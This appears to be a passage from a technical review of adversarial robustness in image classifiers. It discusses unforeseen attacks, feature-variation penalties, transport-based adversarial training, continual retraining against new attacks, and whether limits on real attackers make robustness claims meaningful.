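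Real networks need not behave this way. With the threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 to a black background pixel doesn't change the feature, but shifting a white stroke onto that pixel takes it from 0 to 1. This may partly explain why shifts alone reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained MNIST network to 34.1%, while the ordinary network kept 89.8%.

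The bound also applies to loss, not accuracy. Cross-entropy guarantees that an image is classified correctly only when it is below ln 2, about 0.69, so a model with an average loss of 0.69 or more could misclassify every image.

### Penalising variation

The bound suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training:

adversarial loss + λ·V_known.

This method, variation regularisation, resembles TRADES but compares the features of clean and altered images instead of their probabilities. In principle, computing the penalty requires running an attack that pushes the features as far as possible from where they started.

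*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, reports that a stronger penalty on feature variation improved robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowered clean accuracy. This trade-off arises because a network could eliminate variation by giving every image the same features, which would leave it unable to tell classes apart.

Kaufmann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added the penalty to PAT on ImageNet-100. UA2 rose from 26.2% to 29.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%. The gain is modest, and the network still misclassifies about seven in ten attacked images.

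No theory yet identifies which attacks a given defence will withstand, and *Position* states that researchers understand little about this. This gap is the missing link between V_known and V_new.

### Work from 2026

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, still describe robustness to diverse threat models as an open problem, even for certified defences. They drop the fixed budget and let the attacker move each image z to any z′, at a cost:

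loss at z′ − λ‖z′ − z‖₂².

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that PGD-style attacks move images further than necessary because they treat each image separately. Suppose two images of the same class have only two colour values, (0, 0) and (4, 0) in arbitrary units, and the attack moves the first to (4, 1) and the second to (0, 1). Each squared distance is 17, for a total of 34. Swapping the destinations produces the same two altered images, and so the same total loss, but reduces the total squared distance to 2. In the best attack, no such swap would reduce the total. The researchers propose one training method that reassigns altered images between originals and another that prevents unnecessarily long moves by design. They report that the second was more robust overall on CIFAR-10 and in control tasks.

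Removing the budget still leaves a norm, because the penalty on the attacker is squared Euclidean distance. The one-pixel shift has a squared length of 30, which is 120 times the square of the usual ℓ2 budget, so an attacker under this penalty will rarely use shifts.

Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network addresses unforeseen sizes of attack but not unforeseen kinds. It takes the attack budget as an input, and a user facing a rotated image would have no sensible budget to enter. The input does seem to matter, since ordinary PGD training with randomly drawn budgets was about six points less accurate, both on clean images and at 8/255.

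### Updating a network as attacks appear

A defender may not need to foresee every attack if they can quickly train the network to resist new ones. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation. The makers of an ad blocker can collect the new adverts and retrain it. Continual robust training fine-tunes a deployed network on each new attack while trying to preserve its robustness to the old ones.

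Results suggest two difficulties in training against several attacks. Jiang and Singh found that fine-tuning on a new attack can quickly erase robustness to earlier ones. Keeping the old attacks in the training set avoids this, but can leave the network less robust to each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. Kang and colleagues trained one network jointly on ℓ∞ changes of 16/255 and Elastic distortions of size 8. It scored 69 against ℓ∞ and 43 against Elastic, while networks trained on only one of these attacks, at the same size, scored 89 and 91.

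The network's users also remain exposed between the first attack and the update. A variation penalty might limit the damage in that period, and a network whose features already change little should need a smaller correction. These are inferences from the bound and depend on the same missing link between the old and new attacks.

### Endless attacks and limited attackers

Training on a finite list of attacks cannot guarantee robustness to everything outside the list. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this objection to training on several threat models, and support it with a network trained on the worst of four attacks, which kept 21.4% accuracy against those four but 1.1% against LPA. The threshold filters show why a longer list may not fix this, since a network can handle every listed change perfectly and still fail on changes just beyond them.

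A common reply is that real attackers are limited too. Someone who sticks tape on a road sign can't adjust 3,072 colour values independently, and an advertiser has to keep the advert readable. If a defender knows these limits, the relevant attacks may form a small set. For example, three numbers describe any combination of rotation and shift, and training on the worst of ten sampled transformations recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

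But the limits have to match what real attackers can do. An attacker's lack of skill or information is little protection, since ten random rotations and shifts, chosen without any knowledge of the network, reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.6% to 20.1%. Real attackers also don't have to be subtle. *Position* notes that most research on unforeseen attacks concerns changes people can't see, although visible ones are possible in computer vision. A perceptual limit like PAT's excludes a bright sticker, which may be the easiest attack to carry out.

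The reply therefore works for a particular system whose designers can state what an attacker can change and test all of it. It doesn't support a general claim that a classifier is robust. The objection to that claim still holds, and the ImageNet-UA results support it. Among the networks in the table above, even the best kept only 14.2% accuracy under its worst core attack, and better attacks would probably lower that figure.
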